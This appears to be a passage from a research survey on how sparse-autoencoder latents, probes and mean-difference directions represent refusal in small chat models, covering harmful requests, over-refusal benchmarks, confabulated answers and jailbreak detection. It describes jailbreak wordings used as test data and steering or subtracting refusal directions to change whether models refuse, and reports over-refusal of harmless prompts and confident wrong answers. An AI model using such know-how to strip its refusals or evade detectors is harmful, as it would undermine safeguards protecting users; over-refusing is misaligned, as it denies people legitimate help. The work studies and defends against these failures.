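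In the chat dictionary, the activation rule and the cosine rule select the same latent, number 25840, which fires on the marker tokens at the end of harmful requests. In the Pile dictionary, the rules select different latents. Latent 9542 has the largest activation difference. It also fires on marker tokens, but often at the end of a reply, and has no obvious connection with refusal. Latent 25271 has the highest cosine and tends to fire on or near words such as "bomb" and "terrorists". Kissane and colleagues describe it as a coarser latent for references to harm. When the rules select different latents, it may be a sign that the dictionary has no clear latent for the concept, though a single pair of SAEs can't establish this.

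Even in the chat dictionary, it takes several latents to represent the whole direction. Latent 25840 has a coefficient of 1.55 in the sum. The latent with the next largest coefficient, 0.92, fires in similar places, often when the request is sexual, so the dictionary seems to have partly split the concept between the two. The third coefficient, −0.79, is for a latent for the end of harmless instructions. If the three decoder directions were at right angles and nothing else contributed, latent 25840 would have a cosine of 0.79 with the direction. Further terms at right angles would lower that figure, while overlaps between decoder directions could raise or lower it.

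The gap probably exists because web text often mentions harm but rarely contains requests for help causing it. An SAE with about 32,000 latents reconstructs its training text better if it uses them for more frequent patterns. The same explanation applies to the London boroughs without latents in *Scaling Monosemanticity*. One can therefore look for a refusal latent in a much wider SAE or in one trained on text with more harmful requests. Kissane and colleagues tried only the second approach. In their tests, an SAE trained on about 100 million tokens of user instructions alone reconstructed the refusal direction better than the Pile SAE, which was trained on four times as much text.

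They also trained two SAEs on the same two datasets using activations from the base model, Qwen1.5 0.5B before chat training. They tested these SAEs on the chat model's refusal direction. The base-model SAE trained on chats reconstructed the direction better than the chat-model SAE trained on the Pile, and its best latent was also closer to the direction. The training data therefore mattered more than the model that supplied the activations.

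Kissane and colleagues trained only one SAE, with one random seed, for each combination of model and text. Many latents don't reappear when the seed changes, so the exact size of the gap between best-matching latents could be partly luck. Luck is less likely to explain why there is a gap at all, since chat data helped with both models. However, the result comes from one very small model and one type of SAE. Kissane and colleagues also mention earlier work on Phi-3 Mini, where it took combinations of latents to match the effect of the refusal direction, whereas a single latent was enough in their own interventions.

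In *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, Yeo, Prakash and colleagues (2025) took Gemma Scope SAEs for five middle layers of Gemma 2 2B and continued training them on LmSys-Chat-1M. The original SAEs reconstructed the refusal direction with a cosine of 0.86, and the retrained ones reached 0.98. This reduced the share of the direction's squared length missing from the reconstruction from 26% to 4%. On harmful prompts, the retrained SAEs preserved the model's predictions no better than the originals, so a general measure of quality would not have shown the improvement. Some of the gain could come from longer training rather than from the chat data, because the comparison didn't include SAEs trained on the same amount of extra web text. The cosines also describe the sum over all latents, so they don't show whether the best single latent improved.

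Researchers still often train SAEs for chat models on ordinary text. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trained SAEs for three Qwen3 chat models on FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages, and measured reconstruction on held-out pages from the same source. The Qwen1.5 results suggest that such scores are a poor measure of how well an SAE represents refusal.

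They also used a different matching rule. They took one harmful request with a written refusal and selected latents that fired often and strongly on the refusal's tokens. With only one example and no harmless reply for comparison, latents for apologies, computers or the assistant's tone could qualify just as easily as latents for refusal. Their interventions indicated that some of the selected latents influence refusal. But the rule uses tokens from after the refusal has begun, while the usual refusal direction is computed from the prompt. A latent could therefore detect the wording of a refusal well and still have a low cosine similarity with that direction.

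### Latents for harm and latents for refusal

Yeo and colleagues tried to separate recognizing harm from refusing. They studied the chat versions of Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B with public SAEs trained on the base models. In each layer, they took the ten latents whose decoder directions had the highest cosine similarity with the model's refusal direction, and kept those with the largest estimated effect on refusing. They did this separately for seven categories of harmful request, such as fraud and physical harm.

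Seven latents in Gemma and ten in Llama appeared in the sets for all seven categories. Yeo and colleagues call these the refusal latents, and treat the ones that appeared for only some categories as harm latents. These definitions rule out any overlap between the two groups, so the evidence that the division is meaningful comes from how the latents behave, not from the lack of overlap.

The refusal latents are most active on the marker tokens at the end of the prompt, while harm latents often respond to particular words in the request. For example, a latent described as "risky behavior" fires on the word "overdosing". Changing the harm latents altered the activations of the refusal latents much more than changing a random set 100 times as large. The refusal latents influenced the reply more directly than the harm latents did, especially in Llama. These results fit a sequence in which the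 model first represents the harmful content and then, partly as a result, represents that it should decline.

The refusal and harm latents also respond differently to changes in a request's wording. When a model answered a harmful request in disguised wording but refused it in plain wording, the refusal latents fired much more weakly on the disguised version. The harm latents changed less, particularly in Llama. The drop in the refusal latents is close to guaranteed, because the researchers selected those latents for their effect on refusal and then selected pairs in which only one version led to a refusal. The smaller change in the harm latents is more informative, because it suggests that a model can still represent the harmful content of a request that it answers.

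The refusal latents were also closer to the refusal direction, with a cosine of 0.23 compared with 0.19 for the harm latents. The gap is small, and the selection probably narrows it, because both sets come from the ten latents closest to the direction in each layer, which excludes any harm latent at right angles to it. Both values are well above the roughly 0.08 expected from the best of 16,384 random directions in Gemma 2 2B, but a latent with a cosine of 0.23 accounts for only about 5% of the direction's squared length. The cosines are probably lower than they would be within one layer, because the refusal direction comes from a single layer and the latents from many.

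Such a modest cosine was also an unreliable guide to what a latent does. When Yeo and colleagues ranked all latents in all layers by cosine alone, the top of the list contained causally relevant latents in Llama but not in Gemma. They suspect that the ranking favoured the layer the refusal direction came from, so they took the top ten latents from each layer instead.

Filtering latents by cosine similarity and then ranking them by estimated effect worked best in both models. Ranking by activation difference often selected irrelevant latents, as did ranking by estimated effect without the filter. In Gemma, the unfiltered ranking included latents for creativity and programming syntax, because the estimate depends on the first word of the reply, and a refusal and a helpful answer differ in many ways besides refusing. Even with the filter, Yeo and colleagues report that some of the selected latents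 had no clear connection with harm or refusal. Several of the refusal latents seem to represent caution or the need for approval, which an SAE could easily learn from ordinary text about product safety or medical advice.

The mean difference can mix harm and refusal too. Write $\mu^{\text{harm}}_{\text{ref}}$ for the mean activation on harmful requests that the model refuses, $\mu^{\text{safe}}_{\text{ans}}$ for the mean on harmless requests that it answers, and so on. Then

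$$\mu^{\text{harm}}_{\text{ref}} - \mu^{\text{safe}}_{\text{ans}} = \left(\mu^{\text{harm}}_{\text{ref}} - \mu^{\text{harm}}_{\text{ans}}\right) + \left(\mu^{\text{harm}}_{\text{ans}} - \mu^{\text{safe}}_{\text{ans}}\right).$$

The first bracket compares harmful requests that the model refused with harmful requests that it answered, and the second compares harmful with harmless requests among those it answered. If a model refuses every harmful request in the dataset and answers every harmless one, the data can't be used to distinguish refusal from harmfulness.

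Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*, collected all four groups for the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. They compared the usual direction, on the left of the equation, with the difference between refused and answered harmless requests. The cosine between them was about 0.10, though the two should have been similar if both mainly represented refusal. Noise in the small group of wrongly refused harmless requests can't explain this, because averaging over many samples raised the cosine only to about 0.12. The direction from answered to refused harmful requests had a cosine of 0.47 with the usual direction, but only 0.28 with the direction from answered to refused harmless requests.

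Joad and colleagues conclude that the usual direction is specific to the contrast between harmful and harmless requests rather than a general axis of refusal. Their exact numbers call for caution because refusals were not assigned at random. Harmless requests that a model refuses tend to resemble harmful ones, and harmful requests that it answers may be milder or less clearly worded, so each comparison also includes differences in content. On XSTest, a benchmark that mixes unsafe requests with harmless ones in similar wording, the cosine with the direction for harmless refusals was 0.39 instead of 0.10. Still, a latent that represented only the decision to refuse could have a rather low cosine with the refusal direction in this model because of the labels used to compute that direction, not because of a flaw in the SAE.

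### Eleven kinds of refusal

Joad and colleagues mainly wanted to find out whether different kinds of refusal share a direction. Chat models decline some requests because they are harmful and others because they are impossible, unclear or better suited to a professional. The researchers took prompts for 11 kinds of refusal from four benchmarks and computed a mean difference for each kind, using 32 prompts that the model should decline and 32 that it should answer. They used activations from layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, at one of the marker tokens just before the reply.

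The cosines between pairs of the 11 directions range from −0.06 to 0.92. Joad and colleagues describe values of 0.4 to 0.6 as typical, but only 18 of the 55 pairs fall in that range. Sampling error explains little of this spread, because directions from separate samples of the same kind had average cosines of 0.97 to 0.99. The table compares each direction with the one for general harmful requests from the WildGuardMix benchmark. That direction is the closest of the 11 to the direction of Arditi and colleagues. The table's last column gives the average match between each direction and a sum of SAE latents.

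| Kind of request | Cosine with the general harm direction | Mean cosine with the sum of latents |
|---|---|---|
| General harmful requests (WildGuardMix) | 1 | 0.92 |
| Help with crimes | 0.73 | 0.95 |
| Hate speech | 0.70 | 0.93 |
| Safety concerns (CoCoNot) | 0.66 | 0.85 |
| Inappropriate topics | 0.65 | 0.95 |
| Over-refusal (XSTest) | 0.63 | 0.97 |
| Unqualified professional advice | 0.51 | 0.93 |
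| Questions with no determinate answer | 0.31 | 0.90 |
| Unsupported tasks | 0.30 | 0.89 |
| Treating the model as human | 0.23 | 0.97 |
| Incomplete requests | 0.13 | 0.85 |

The directions fall into two groups. The first involves safety or content policy, and the second is the last four in the table, where the model can't sensibly do what the user wants. Some of these last four resemble questions that a model refuses for lack of knowledge. Joad and colleagues describe the XSTest row as harmless prompts that models wrongly refuse, but according to their appendix, the prompts on the refusal side are the benchmark's unsafe ones. That would explain why the row belongs with the safety group.

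The average cosine over all 55 pairs is 0.55. This implies that the 11 directions, each scaled to length 1, have a mean cosine of 0.77 with their average. The directions are clearly different, but they share a good deal.

Some of their similarity may come from the experiment's design. Ten of the 11 kinds draw their harmless prompts from the same pool, in WildGuardMix. If the mean activations for two kinds of refusal and for the harmless prompts were all the same distance from a common centre, in perpendicular directions, the two kinds of refusal would have nothing in common. Their mean differences would still have a cosine of 0.5, because both subtract the same harmless mean. The actual average is close to this, at 0.55.

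The full set of cosines gives some support to this explanation. The four directions from SorryBench, a benchmark of unsafe requests, have an average cosine of 0.48 with the last four kinds in the table, while the general harm direction averages only 0.24 with the same four. The harmful and harmless prompts for the general harm direction both come from WildGuardMix, so any difference in style between benchmarks cancels out. For SorryBench and CoCoNot, that difference remains in the mean difference, and their directions could resemble each other partly because neither benchmark is WildGuardMix. Benchmarks can't explain everything, however, because the prompts with safety concerns come from CoCoNot, like the last four kinds, yet their direction has a cosine of 0.89 with the one for help with crimes.

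The 11 directions were more similar in their effects on the models than in their geometry. Strengthening any of them made the models refuse more requests of every sort, including harmless ones, although the wording of the refusals differed. Joad and colleagues compare this to a single control knob. But at high strengths nearly every reply is a refusal, so the refusal rates have little room to differ. At moderate strengths, the safety directions had noticeably larger effects than most of the others. Other interventions indicated that refusals of unsafe requests and refusals of impossible ones do not rely on exactly the same components.

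### Rebuilding the directions from several latents

To find out what the directions share, Joad and colleagues looked for refusal latents in Gemma Scope dictionaries for the same model. They ranked the latents by how much more often they fired on harmful requests that the model refused than on harmless ones that it answered:

$$P(f_i > 0 \mid \text{refused}) - P(f_i > 0 \mid \text{answered}).$$

This matching rule doesn't use how strongly a latent fires, so it doesn't favour latents that are active on nearly all text, as the activation rule can. But it also misses latents that are always active and fire much more strongly before a refusal.

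They then took the top-ranked latents for each kind of refusal and added up their contributions on each prompt:

$$\hat r(h) = \sum_{i \in T} f_i(h)\, d_i,$$

where $T$ is the set of selected latents. The mean cosine between this sum and the mean-difference direction for the same kind ranged from 0.85 to 0.97, as the last column of the table shows. The spread was largest for CoCoNot's safety concerns, with a standard deviation of 0.21 over prompts, so the sum must match that direction poorly on some of them.

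These cosines are much higher than any for a single latent in this section, but they are for a sum of latents, which can match a direction closely even when none of its parts does. If ten latents contribute equally, with decoder directions at right angles, and their sum has a cosine of 0.92 with the refusal direction, then their individual cosines with it average only 0.29. That is not far from the 0.23 that Yeo and colleagues found for refusal latents in other models. With 100 latents, the average would be 0.09. Joad and colleagues do not report the number of latents alongside these cosines, but their interventions use the top ten, because smaller sets gave unstable results and larger ones brought in irrelevant latents. The evidence therefore suggests that a small group of latents matches the refusal direction better than any single latent does, although one latent may still contribute much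 more than the others.

The highest values are somewhat surprising because the sum contains only latents that fire more often on refused requests, while the mean difference also includes latents that stop firing on them, like the third one in the chat dictionary of Kissane and colleagues. Also, in Gemma 2 2B, the unmodified SAEs reached only 0.86 with all their latents. The results don't directly contradict each other, because the studies use different models and calculate the cosine differently, and Joad and colleagues used SAEs trained on the chat model's own activations.

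A component common to all the prompts could inflate the cosines. If some of the selected latents fired on every refused request, they would push each sum towards what the 11 directions have in common. The average of the 11 directions, which contains no information about the kind of request, already gives a mean cosine of 0.77. The sums of latents give 0.92, which is less impressive against that baseline than it would be against zero.

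However, a common component can't be the whole explanation. If the sums for general harmful requests and for incomplete requests were the same vector, it would be 23 degrees from the direction for general harmful requests and 31 degrees from the direction for incomplete requests. The two directions could then be at most 55 degrees apart, with a cosine of at least 0.58, but their actual cosine is 0.13. The sums must therefore differ between kinds of refusal, so the selected latents carry some information about the kind. Joad and colleagues describe a control with random latents, but it applies to their interventions, not to these cosines. To find how much the common component contributes, one could compare each sum with the directions for the other ten kinds and compute the sum from the same latents on harmless prompts.

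### A shared core and a specialised tail

Joad and colleagues attribute both the overlap and the differences to a core of latents shared by all kinds of refusal and a tail of latents specific to particular kinds. To measure the core, they listed the 1,000 top-ranked latents for each kind. At layer 20, 893 of the dictionary's 16,384 latents were on all 11 lists, and the counts at layers 9 and 31 were almost the same. Even two random lists of 1,000 would share only about 61 latents, so these counts are far too high to be due to chance.

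The overlap between the lists may still be weak evidence about refusal. A latent that never fires on the prompts has a difference of zero. An SAE of this width often has fewer than 100 active latents at one token, and the token here is the same marker in every prompt, so the active latents probably overlap a good deal from prompt to prompt. There may well be fewer than 1,000 latents that fire more often before a refusal. In that case, latents with a difference of zero fill the rest of each list. If the software also breaks ties in the same order every time, the same silent latents appear on all 11 lists. This explanation would fit the finding that only about 280 latents appear on some lists but not all.

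The top ten latents on each list are better evidence, because they are unlikely to include latents tied at zero. Joad and colleagues name seven latents that recur across settings and 13 specific to one kind of request. The second group includes latents for harassment, help with crimes, exact predictions of the future and the translation of audio recordings. This fits the idea of a core and a tail, though a core of about seven latents is much smaller than one of 893.

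It is less clear what the shared latents represent. The researchers gave GPT-4 the 20 prompts that activated each latent most strongly and asked it to describe the latent, first for all benchmarks combined and then for individual categories. The descriptions changed with the prompts. GPT-4 described latent 550 as "Commissioned public-harm communications" for the combined data, but as a request for an unsupported medium for CoCoNot. Latent 7137 seemed to represent missing input in the combined data, malware and the publication of private information in the crime prompts, and the transcription of attached files in the unsupported tasks.

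Joad and colleagues take this as a sign that the latents depend on context. The latents might also represent something broader common to all these prompts, such as a demand for a finished product that the model does not or cannot supply. GPT-4 would not identify this if given only prompts about crime or only prompts about audio files. A description based on one benchmark can therefore make a general latent look like a close match for a specific concept. Giving GPT-4 prompts that the model answers, alongside those it refuses, would help distinguish general latents from specific ones.

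## Refusing questions the model cannot answer

A chat model may also decline a question because it lacks the information to answer. When it fails to decline, it often gives a fluent, confident and wrong answer. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, Kazei (2026) looked for the difference between these two responses in the activations just before the reply begins. He obtained a direction for this difference in four ways: from a probe, a mean difference, a single SAE latent, and a vector optimised for its effect on the output.

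### Refusals and wrong answers

Kazei's question set has 784 questions on science, history, culture and cinema. 143 are about well-known facts and 153 about obscure ones, all from before the model's knowledge cutoff, when its training data end. The other 488 are about later events. Without the obscure questions, nearly all the wrong answers would be about recent events, and a probe could predict them just by detecting the date. When asked one of the obscure questions, who won the Academy Award for Best Actor at the 1968 ceremony, Qwen3-1.7B, the small chat model at the centre of the study, confidently names the wrong actor.

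The model answered 235 questions correctly, refused 147 and got 402 wrong, according to labels the same model produced in a separate run. A second grader, Gemini with web search, agreed with 87% of the labels. All 147 refusals were on questions about events after the cutoff, and nearly all began with a phrase such as "As of my knowledge cutoff in 2023". The model therefore seems to refuse when a question sounds like it is about recent events, rather than whenever it lacks the answer.

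The probe separates the 147 refusals from the 402 wrong answers. Kazei takes the activation at the last token of the prompt, rescales each of its 2,048 entries to the same standard deviation, and keeps only the 16 directions along which the activations vary most. He fits a logistic regression on the resulting 16 numbers and tests it on questions left out of the fit. Without this reduction, the probe would have far more weights than examples.

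He also trained four classifiers that use only the question. One uses its words, and the others use properties such as its length, the year it mentions, its subject and its difficulty category. The probe was most accurate in the last layer, at 89.4%. The best of these baselines reached 82.0%, and always predicting that the model would answer wrongly gave 73.2%. On questions about events after the cutoff, the probe reached 87.0% and the best baseline 77.4%. The activations therefore seem to contain information about whether the model will refuse that simple text classifiers miss. The size of the gap is uncertain, because the probe's lead over the word-based classifier fell from 7.7 to 3.9 points with Gemini's labels.

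### Choosing latent 2191

The dictionary comes from Qwen-Scope, a public collection by the Qwen team. It has 32,768 latents, of which 50 are active at a time, and it reads the residual stream after the last layer. The team trained it on the base model, but Kazei applies it to the chat model. He ranked the latents in three ways:

1. by how strongly they fire when the encoder receives the probe direction, scaled to the length of a typical activation;
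2. by the dot product of their decoder direction with the probe direction;
3. by the standardised difference between their mean activations on refusals and on wrong answers.

Latent 2191 was the only one in the top eight of all three rankings. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the first two rankings both start from the probe direction and only the third is independent of it. The first ranking also has the problem that Mayne and colleagues found when they fed a mean difference into an encoder.

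Kazei interpreted each latent by passing its decoder direction through the model's output layer to see which tokens it makes more likely. For latent 2191, these are versions of the word "as", including its Chinese equivalents. Six other latents fire more on refusals. He describes them as representing hedging about the present moment (4314), formal words such as "hereby" (17077), polite words such as "may" (14361), "please" (16612), the first person (8875) and apologies (14034). In his account, the refusal direction is a mixture of these registers, and only latent 2191 produces the opening word.

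Latent 2191, which Kazei chose to represent refusal, fires on all the refusals but also on 49% of the wrong answers. If every positive activation counted as a predicted refusal, only about 43% of those predictions would be right, and the overall accuracy would be 64%, lower than from predicting "wrong answer" every time. Latent 4314, the best at detecting refusals, fires on 82% of them and on 12% of the wrong answers, which implies an accuracy of about 86%. That is close to the probe's 89%, but the probe was scored on questions left out of its fit, and latent 4314 on the same questions Kazei used to identify it.

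Much of latent 2191's weakness as a classifier comes from its cut-off. When Kazei scored examples by projecting their activations onto the latent's decoder direction, the AUROC was 0.895, compared with 0.944 for the probe. The decoder and probe directions are almost at a right angle, but they evidently rank the same examples nearly equally well.

### Two groups of directions

The mean difference compares refusals with wrong answers, as the probe does. Kazei used no examples of refusals for the optimised vector. He took the activations for half of the wrong answers and trained a single vector of fixed length so that adding it made a list of opening words, such as "As" and "There", as likely as possible. The table gives the cosines he reports between the directions, with the corresponding angles.

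| Pair of directions | Cosine | Angle |
|---|---|---|
| Latent 2191 and the optimised vector | 0.64 | 50° |
| Probe and mean difference | 0.46 | 63° |
| Probe on all questions and probe on post-cutoff questions | 0.33 | 71° |
| Latent 2191 and the probe on post-cutoff questions | 0.25 | 76° |
| Optimised vector and mean difference | 0.25 | 76° |
| Optimised vector and the probe on post-cutoff questions | 0.22 | 77° |
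| Latent 2191 and the probe on all questions | 0.16 | 81° |

Kazei divides the directions into two families. The first contains the directions that come from labelled examples, which have cosines of 0.33–0.59 with one another. The second contains latent 2191 and the optimised vector, which have a cosine of 0.64. Cosines between the families are 0.09–0.27. All of these values are above the chance level of about 0.02, but the lowest cosine within the first family is only slightly above the highest between the two.

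The probe direction for this behaviour isn't stable either, because it depends heavily on which wrong answers one includes. The two versions of the probe share all 147 refusals and 246 of the wrong answers, but their cosine is only 0.33. Some difference is expected, since many of the wrong answers in the version for all questions are about older events, so that probe can use the date as a clue.

The reduction to 16 components also limits how well the probe could match latent 2191. No direction within those 16 dimensions has a cosine above 0.37 with the latent's decoder direction. The probe's cosine is 0.16, less than half of that maximum, so the reduction can't be the only reason for the mismatch. Mixing the latent's direction into the probe didn't improve the AUROC, which suggests that the part of that direction missing from the probe isn't needed to tell the examples apart.

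The probe and the mean difference are 63° apart, as expected from the algebra of the two methods. The mean difference has 96% of its length in the plane of the two directions along which the activations vary most, compared with 47% for the probe. The mean difference also favours words about the present, such as "current" and "currently", along with the opening words. It includes the recency of the topic, which the probe largely corrects for.

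### Adding each direction to the activations

Kazei tested whether directions this far apart have different effects by adding each one, once, to the activation at the last token of the prompt after the last layer. He measured the length of the added vector relative to the average length of an activation. He then counted how often the model's first word became a typical opening word for a refusal, using 201 wrong answers that he had not used to train the optimised vector.

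| Dose | Probe | Latent 2191 | Optimised vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 13% | 20% | 22% |
| 0.12 | 22% | 40% | 54% |
| 0.21 | 29% | 64% | 97% |
| 0.30 | 35% | 91% | 100% |
| 0.46 | 45% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.91 | 92% | 100% | 100% |

All three directions produce refusal openings in nearly every case if the dose is high enough. Kazei concludes that the latent needs about half the probe's dose. This conclusion is based on smaller tests, in which the latent changed the first word on all 30 questions at a dose of 0.46 and the probe did so on 97% at 0.91. In the larger sample, the latent needs closer to a third of the probe's dose, reaching 91% at 0.30, while the probe reaches 92% at 0.91.

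The last step of the model explains how such different directions can have the same effect. After the last layer, the model rescales the activation $h$ to a standard length, multiplies each entry by a fixed gain $g$, and computes a score for every token $v$ from its output vector $e_v$. If one adds a direction $d$ of length 1 at strength $\alpha$, the score is

$$\frac{e_v \cdot \big(g \odot (h + \alpha d)\big)}{\text{rms}(h + \alpha d)},$$

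where $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry and rms is the root mean square of the entries. The denominator is the same for every token, so it can't change which token comes first. "As" therefore overtakes a rival word $r$ when

$$\alpha\,(u \cdot d) > -\,u \cdot h, \qquad u = g \odot (e_{\text{As}} - e_r).$$

Only the component of $d$ along $u$ affects the first word. For example, two directions that each have a cosine of 0.3 with $u$, and whose remaining components are orthogonal, have a cosine of only 0.09 with each other, but they would change the first word at the same dose.

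The probe direction has a cosine of 0.25 with latent 2191, so it would require four times the latent's dose if it worked only through its component along that latent. The actual dose is smaller. Kazei's explanation is that the rest of the probe direction also makes other openings, such as "There", more likely.

The intervention produced refusal openings more often than actual refusals. In a test on 30 wrong answers, the probe direction at a dose of 0.9 produced a refusal opening in 97% of replies, but only 30% of the full replies were refusals. The others went on to give an answer, for example "As of 2024, the film was directed by" followed by the wrong name. Latent 2191 and the optimised vector had about the same refusal rate, as did forcing the reply to start with "As" (37%).

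Kazei considers these similar rates consistent with the whole effect coming from the first word. The set-up all but guarantees this. Attention in each layer reads that layer's input, so the activation after the last layer is used only to predict the next token. The added direction can change the rest of the reply only by changing the first word, so two directions that produce the same first word must give the same reply, apart from numerical noise. The agreement between the directions is therefore evidence about how the model chooses one word, but it is little evidence about how the model decides whether it knows the answer.

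Subtracting the directions gave a clearer result. Of 30 questions the model had refused, it still refused only 6 to 12 when one of the three directions was subtracted at a dose of 0.3, compared with 29 or 30 for random directions. Most of the lost refusals became wrong answers, so removing the refusal opening did not uncover knowledge the model had been withholding.

### What separates the examples and what writes the first word

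Kazei interprets one family of directions as describing what separates the refusals from the wrong answers, and the other as describing what produces the first word. The best evidence is that the optimised vector ended up close to latent 2191, even though it was trained using only a list of words and no refusals. Further support comes from refitting the probe on activations from before the final rescaling, where Kazei adds the directions. The refitted probe classified the examples about as well as the original (88.9%), but at a dose of 0.9 it changed only 41% of first words, compared with 92%.

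Adding the probe direction makes latent 4314, the dictionary's best detector of refusals, fire more strongly, while adding the direction of latent 2191 gradually stops it from firing. The model's response begins with the same word in both cases, but adding the direction of latent 2191 produces an activation that looks less like that of a natural refusal.

Kazei groups the probe and the mean difference together as directions that separate examples, although Sadeghi and Becker found the mean difference better for steering. The results are compatible because changing a preference for true answers is a different task from producing one particular word. The division can also be between two supervised directions, rather than between supervised directions and SAE latents. *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026) uses two probes for unsolvable maths problems, one for what the model knows and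 one for what it puts into words, and steers along each.

The evidence for Kazei's interpretation is limited because it comes from one author and mainly from one small model. Most of the interventions use 30 questions per condition, so a rate of 30% has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 15–49%. He repeated the intervention with a probe direction at layer 19 of Gemma 2 2B, where later layers still process the change. Doses of 0.31 and 0.92 turned 30% and 40% of wrong answers into refusals, compared with 3–20% for random directions. This is better evidence that a probe direction can influence the decision itself, but he did not test an SAE latent there. Llama 3.2 3B refuses almost every question it can't answer about recent events, so only 12 wrong answers were available, too few for a clear result.

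The dictionary is a more serious weakness because it explains only 50% of the variance in these activations. A better dictionary might contain a latent closer to the probe. Part of the problem may be that the SAE was trained on the base model, although Kissane and colleagues found that, for harmful requests, the training text mattered more than the choice between base and chat model.

SAE latents for chat models also align only weakly with probes. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025) searched SAEs for the chat version of Gemma 2, each with about 131,000 latents, for latents that indicate whether a question can be answered. They used 2,000 questions about short passages, half of them unanswerable, and chose the latents that worked best as classifiers. The best single latents were about 80% accurate, and the probes about 90%. Probes trained with different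 random seeds were very similar to one another, but the latents had only a low cosine similarity with them. The best latent was the closest to the probes, and combinations of several latents were closer still.

Neither the probe nor the latents gave a reliable general direction for answerability. When Heindrich and colleagues applied the classifiers to other kinds of question, some latents did as well as the probe on one dataset, and a few did fairly well on questions about celebrities, where the probe did badly. The latents did poorly on yes-or-no questions. The dictionary contained good latents for some of these datasets, but the search on the original questions had not selected them. Combining latents improved accuracy on the original questions but did not beat the best single latent on the others, so a closer geometric match with a probe did not bring better generalisation.

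### Known and unknown names

Latent 2191 acts at the end of the process. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2025) studied an earlier stage, in which the model recognises the person or thing a question is about. They asked Gemma 2 models for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts right, and as unknown if it got all of them wrong.

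They then compared how often each latent fired on the last token of known and unknown names. For each of the two groups, they selected the latent with the highest worst-case difference across the four types of name:

$$\max_{i}\ \min_{t}\ \big[P(f_i > 0 \mid \text{unknown}, t) - P(f_i > 0 \mid \text{known}, t)\big],$$

with the terms reversed for the known-name latent. Here $t$ is the type of name and $i$ runs over the latents in all layers, except those that fire on more than 2% of ordinary tokens. Taking the minimum excludes a latent that works only for films, for example. The best latents were in the middle layers.

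On 283 songs released after the models' knowledge cutoff, the unknown-name latent for Gemma 2 2B fired 53% of the time and the known-name latent 6%. The unknown-name latent fired more often, as expected, but it missed nearly half of the songs. Some of the songs may have been in the training data. Ferrando and colleagues did not compare the latents with a probe or a mean difference, so these results do not show how closely the latents match a supervised direction.

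The latents come from base-model SAEs, but they also affect the chat models. When Ferrando and colleagues added the decoder direction of the unknown-name latent at about twice the length of a typical activation, the chat version of Gemma 2 2B refused nearly all questions about unknown names. Removing the direction from the model's weights greatly reduced refusals, while adding the known-name latent reduced them only slightly. Unlike Kazei's intervention, adding the unknown-name direction changes later computation, making the parts of the model that retrieve facts attend less to the name.

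*Does the Model Use the Feature?* (2026) repeats the test with the unknown-name latent on 400 questions. The number of replies in which the model declined to answer rose from 132 to 316. Among these, the number that rejected the name or the question's premise instead of admitting a lack of knowledge rose from 43 to 105, so a single direction can cause several kinds of non-answer.

Kazei found no latent for wrong answers comparable to latent 2191. The strongest candidate fires on words about awards, in 22% of wrong answers and 1% of correct ones, so it reflects the topic. He concludes that Qwen3-1.7B attempts an answer by default and refuses only when a signal is present, apparently the recent date. He contrasts this with the earlier work on Gemma 2 and Claude 3.5 Haiku, where, in his reading, the models refuse by default and latents for known names suppress the refusal. Those models then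 give a wrong answer when the latents suppress refusal by mistake.

The contrast with Gemma is less clear than this suggests. In Ferrando and colleagues' experiments, the unknown-name latent had a much larger effect than the known-name latent, which looks more like a signal that triggers refusal. In the repeat of their test, the unmodified model tried to answer 268 of the 400 questions about unknown names. Kazei's data show a range of refusal rates rather than two types of model. Among post-cutoff questions that the models did not answer correctly, Qwen3-1.7B refused 37%, Gemma 2 2B 55% and Llama 3.2 3B 98%.

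The dictionary or the layer may also explain why Kazei found no latent for wrong answers. Ferrando and colleagues found a latent in an SAE for an older Gemma chat model that fires more strongly before wrong answers than before correct ones, separating the two with an AUROC of 0.73. On ordinary text, it fires on statements that something is unknown or undisclosed. That SAE reads layer 13 of 18, while Kazei searched only after the last layer, where the activation largely encodes the next word.

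Kazei leaves open whether any of these directions are also used in refusing harmful requests, but *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (2026) reports partly shared directions for ambiguous questions, missing knowledge and safety.

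## Harmful intent and sentiment: one latent as a classifier

Two directions can have low cosine similarity and still rank examples in nearly the same order, as Kazei found for the probe and the decoder direction of latent 2191. Users of a detector care mainly about which examples it flags, so accuracy and AUROC matter more to them than cosine similarity. A single latent would be an attractive detector because people can inspect the texts on which it fires. The main question is how much less accurate it is than a probe.

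### Harmful requests in disguise

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team published negative results on this question. They tried to detect harmful intent in messages to the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. They labeled a message harmful if the user wanted help with something harmful, whether or not the model refused, so a successful jailbreak (a wording that gets the model to comply) didn't change the label. This separates harmful intent from refusal, and the two have partly different latents.

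The training data combined harmful requests from HarmBench with ordinary instructions from Alpaca. The researchers added four jailbreaks to harmful requests, including role-plays and a string of characters found by automated search. They also made harmful-looking prompts harmless by changing the task, for example to counting the words in the text. A second, shifted test set had prompts from other sources, two new jailbreaks and two new harmless tasks (repeating the text in capitals and listing synonyms). The training set had 4,046 examples, the validation set 1,014 and the shifted set 3,850.

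A linear probe at layer 20 reached an AUROC of 1.0 on the training and validation sets and 0.999 on the shifted set. The single-latent classifiers were much worse and could not fit even the training set. The design of the data may be one reason, because a latent for harmful content would also fire when the user only asks for a word count of harmful text, and a latent that fires just before a refusal would miss successful jailbreaks.

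Using five or more latents closed most of the gap between a single latent and the dense probe, and about 20 were enough to fit the training set and classify new examples of the same kind. On the shifted set, however, these groups lost more accuracy than the dense probe. Smith and colleagues had expected the opposite, because a classifier with only a few meaningful inputs should have less opportunity to learn accidental patterns.

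Part of the problem is that the SAE loses information. A probe trained on the SAE's reconstructions scored less than 0.002 below the ordinary probe on the training and test sets, but 0.048 below it on the shifted set, which implies an AUROC of about 0.95 there. The reconstruction error therefore contains information that helps a probe generalise, though it makes little difference on familiar data.

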